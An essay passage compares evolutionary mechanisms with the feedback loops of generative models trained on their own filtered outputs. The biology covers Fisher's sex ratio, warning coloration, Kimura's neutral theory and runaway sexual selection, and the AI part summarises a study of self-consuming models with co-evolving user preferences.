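In the host–parasite model, each type does worse when it is common, though only after a delay. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, and it can also arise within a single species. Ronald Fisher used it in 1930 to explain why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose 20 males and 80 females produce 200 young. Each has one father and one mother, so the males average 10 offspring and the females 2.5. Parents who have more sons than usual will therefore have more grandchildren, and genes for producing sons will spread. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, the advantage disappears when the two sexes are equally common.

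The population determines a son's reproductive value, but it does not determine that every offspring has exactly one father and one mother. This kind of selection also protects the rarer sex, whereas a majority vote eliminates rare answers.

#### When it pays to be common

Positive frequency dependence is much closer to voting. Svensson's example is *Heliconius* butterflies, which taste bad and advertise it with bright wing patterns. Birds have to learn what each pattern means, and they kill some butterflies while they do. Suppose an area has 900 butterflies with a red pattern and 100 with a yellow one, and the birds kill 50 of each before they learn. A red butterfly then has about a 6% chance of being killed, and a yellow one has a 50% chance. Selection favours red because it is common, and would have favoured yellow if yellow had been the common pattern.

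Agreement is a reasonable criterion here because a warning pattern is a convention, like driving on the left or the right. Either pattern works if enough butterflies share it. But sharing a pattern protects the butterflies only because they taste bad, and their taste doesn't depend on agreement. If they tasted good, birds would learn to hunt whichever pattern was most common, and sharing one would put the butterflies in more danger. Most mathematical questions also differ from wing patterns, because popularity doesn't make an answer correct.

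Selection need not raise average fitness when each individual's fitness depends on the rest of the population, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a passage that Svensson quotes, Fisher expected a population's average fitness to show no visible change, because growing populations degrade their environments. For example, as trees in a forest evolve to be taller, they shade one another more, and the average tree may get no more light than before.

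### Drift does not explain adaptation

A different objection comes from Kimura's neutral theory. If most change in DNA is random, evolution may be more like unfiltered retraining than the comparison suggests.

The theory makes a surprisingly simple prediction. Suppose each copy of a gene acquires a new neutral mutation with probability $\mu$ per generation, in an asexual population of size $n$. The population then acquires $n\mu$ new neutral mutations per generation. Each has a $1/n$ chance of eventually taking over, so the rate at which neutral mutations replace older variants is

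$$n\mu \times \frac{1}{n} = \mu$$

A larger population produces more neutral mutations, but each is less likely to spread to the whole population, and the two effects cancel. Neutral DNA should therefore change at a steady rate regardless of population size, provided the mutation rate stays the same.

Neutral theory is a claim about how much molecular change is neutral, and it is compatible with selection causing adaptation. Under the theory, selection also stops most harmful mutations from spreading, so DNA can change freely only where changes make little difference to survival or reproduction.

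Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans and their closest relatives have a broken copy of one of the necessary genes. Their ancestors probably got enough vitamin C from fruit, so losing the gene did no harm. The same cells have since copied both the broken gene and genes that are still essential. The broken gene has accumulated many mutations, while selection has kept removing harmful ones from the essential genes.

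This is close to a natural version of the experiments that ran the same training loop with and without a filter. The unfiltered gene lost its function, and copying alone is very unlikely to restore it. Neutral theory therefore supports the first half of the proposed explanation, that filtering matters, but it provides little evidence about where the filter has to come from.

### Runaway sexual selection

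In the first section, Gilestro said that no lineage helps set the criterion by which it is selected. Sexual selection comes closest to contradicting this, because the preferences of one sex can determine which members of the other reproduce, and offspring inherit those preferences.

Fisher explained how such preferences could produce the peacock's tail. Suppose that at first, males with slightly longer tails are healthier. Females who prefer them have healthier offspring, so the preference spreads. Once enough females share it, a long tail is an advantage in itself because it attracts mates, and a female who chooses a long-tailed male will have attractive sons. Tails can then keep getting longer even after the extra length stops helping males survive.

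Russell Lande in 1981 and Mark Kirkpatrick in 1982 modeled this argument mathematically. Their models depend on the same animals carrying both genes for long tails and genes for preferring them. Females with a strong preference mate with long-tailed males, and their young inherit both kinds of gene. Sons carry the preference genes without using them, and daughters do the same with the tail genes. When long-tailed males have more offspring, the preference genes spread too, even if the preference brings females no other benefit.

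A simplified version of Lande's model shows when this runs out of control. For any given level of female preference, there is a tail length at which the extra matings from a longer tail exactly make up for the loss in survival. Call this the balance length. Selection moves the average tail toward it. But each centimetre of growth in the average tail also strengthens the preference and so increases the balance length, say by $b$ centimetres. If the average tail starts $D$ centimetres too short and $b$ is less than 1, it catches up after growing by

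$$\frac{D}{1-b}$$

| Shift in the balance length per centimetre of tail growth | Total growth when the tail starts 4 cm too short |
|---|---|
| 0 cm | 4 cm |
| 0.5 cm | 8 cm |
| 0.9 cm | 40 cm |
| 1 cm or more | The tail never catches up |

The last row shows the runaway case. Even when the tail catches up, the result is partly arbitrary, because each level of preference has a different balance length. Two populations that start with slightly different preferences can end up with very different tails.

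#### What stops it?

A real tail can't keep growing. Beyond some length, each extra centimetre takes so much food to grow and puts a male in so much more danger from predators that no increase in matings can make up for it. The balance length then stops changing, whatever the females prefer.

Being choosy also takes time and energy, because a female has to compare males, but the basic models leave this out. Even a small loss of time or energy gives less choosy females an advantage, so the preference declines unless something sustains it. A steady supply of mutations that shorten tails could sustain it. Selection would then keep pushing tails back toward their former length, which would keep favouring the preference genes that are inherited along with long-tail genes.

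Strong, consistent choice by females should also use up the genetic variation among males, after which being choosy would bring no genetic benefit. Yet females in many species remain choosy, a puzzle biologists call the lek paradox, after leks, the grounds where males of some species gather to display. New mutations may replace some of the lost variation, especially if tail length depends on a male's overall condition and therefore on many genes.

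#### Does it happen?

Good evidence supports some parts of the mechanism. In 1994, Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo reported an experiment on stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of stalks. They bred one line from males with short eyestalks for 13 generations without selecting for female preference. Females in that line came to prefer males with short eyestalks, while unselected females preferred males with long ones. We would expect this result if genes for the trait and genes for the preference are inherited together.

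But it does not show that a runaway process produced the long eyestalks of wild flies. Researchers looking for the same genetic link in other species have often found it weak or absent. An ornament may also be an honest sign of health if only a well-fed male with few parasites can grow one. In that case, the preference is a proxy for health, which exists independently of the preference. These explanations are hard to tell apart in the wild, and both may apply to the same species.

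If runaway sexual selection does happen, it supports the idea that selection by an internal criterion produces traits that aren't adaptations to the outside world. Inherited mating preferences can take over much of the selecting, but they then produce ornaments whose form depends on history and which can make their owners easier for predators to catch.

### When users' tastes follow the model

The joint evolution of tails and preferences that Fisher described has a close counterpart in generative models. Ferbach and colleagues assumed that the people who choose among a model's outputs have fixed tastes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets those tastes change in response to what the model produces.

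Their model describes each output $x$ by a list of features $\varphi(x)$, such as how much a picture looks like a cat or a dog. The users' average taste is another list, $w_t$, and they tend to choose outputs whose features match it. Developers then train the next model on the chosen outputs, and the users' taste moves toward the average features of what the new model produces:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

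Here $p_{t+1}$ is the new model and $\beta$ is the speed at which users adapt. When $\beta = 1$, an extreme case, users like things exactly in proportion to how often they have just seen them. Suppose the model draws 55% cats and 45% dogs, users see a very large number of pictures at a time, and their choices are as sharp as in the paper's main experiments. The share of cats then rises to 67% after one round, 92% after two and 99.9% after three. If the model had started with 55% dogs, the share of dogs would have risen in the same way.

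Wei and colleagues prove that when all the training data comes from the model, the loop can settle permanently on any single output, depending on the starting point. The model converges on an output if that output is already dominant enough, users' tastes are close enough to it, and no other output has the same features. Users' tastes then match the only output the model produces, so they are as satisfied as the model allows, and the problem can't be detected from their ratings.

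Mixing in enough data from a fixed reference source leaves the loop with only one possible end point, which it reaches from any start. With choices as sharp as those in the main experiments, the proof guarantees this only if synthetic data makes up less than about one part in ten billion. In practice, much less reference data was enough.

The experiments used photographs in ten classes. When users initially preferred aeroplanes and all the training data was synthetic, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of each training set came from real photographs, the classes stayed roughly balanced in both cases.

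These experiments are better evidence for the value of reference data than for the effect of changing tastes. The users preferred a single class from the start, and their tastes moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round. Fixed tastes would probably have given nearly the same result, as they did when Ferbach and colleagues rewarded a model for producing aeroplanes. Wei and colleagues also report that changing the speed of adaptation mainly affected how fast preferences moved, and that one class still took over.

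The loop resembles runaway sexual selection because the criterion follows what it selects. But a long tail makes a peacock easier to catch, whereas an aeroplane picture that users like can be copied without any such penalty, however many others there are. The reference data keeps other outputs in circulation, but it provides no test of whether the users' taste is useful for anything. If that data is badly chosen, the loop will reliably settle on a bad result.

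### What a lineage cannot decide

The original claim is partly wrong, because selection does not require an environment independent of the population. A lineage can make its own soil, change the fitness benefit of having sons, create the conditions in which its parasites thrive, and evolve the preferences its members use to choose mates.

In all these cases, though, the population influences the outcome by changing what happens to its members. Earthworms have to loosen the soil, and a preference has to lead to matings that produce living offspring. A population may make much of its environment, but it cannot make a variant successful just by treating it as successful. A model trained on its own majority answers can make an answer successful this way, because its training counts an answer as successful when it agrees with the majority.

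This narrower claim explains why organisms are still really tested in environments they have partly made, but it doesn't guarantee that passing the test will make them better at anything else. The more a variant's success depends on the rest of the population, the less that success may show about the world outside it. The success of a red wing pattern shows little except that other butterflies are red, while a liver that breaks down a plant's poison has to match the plant's chemistry.
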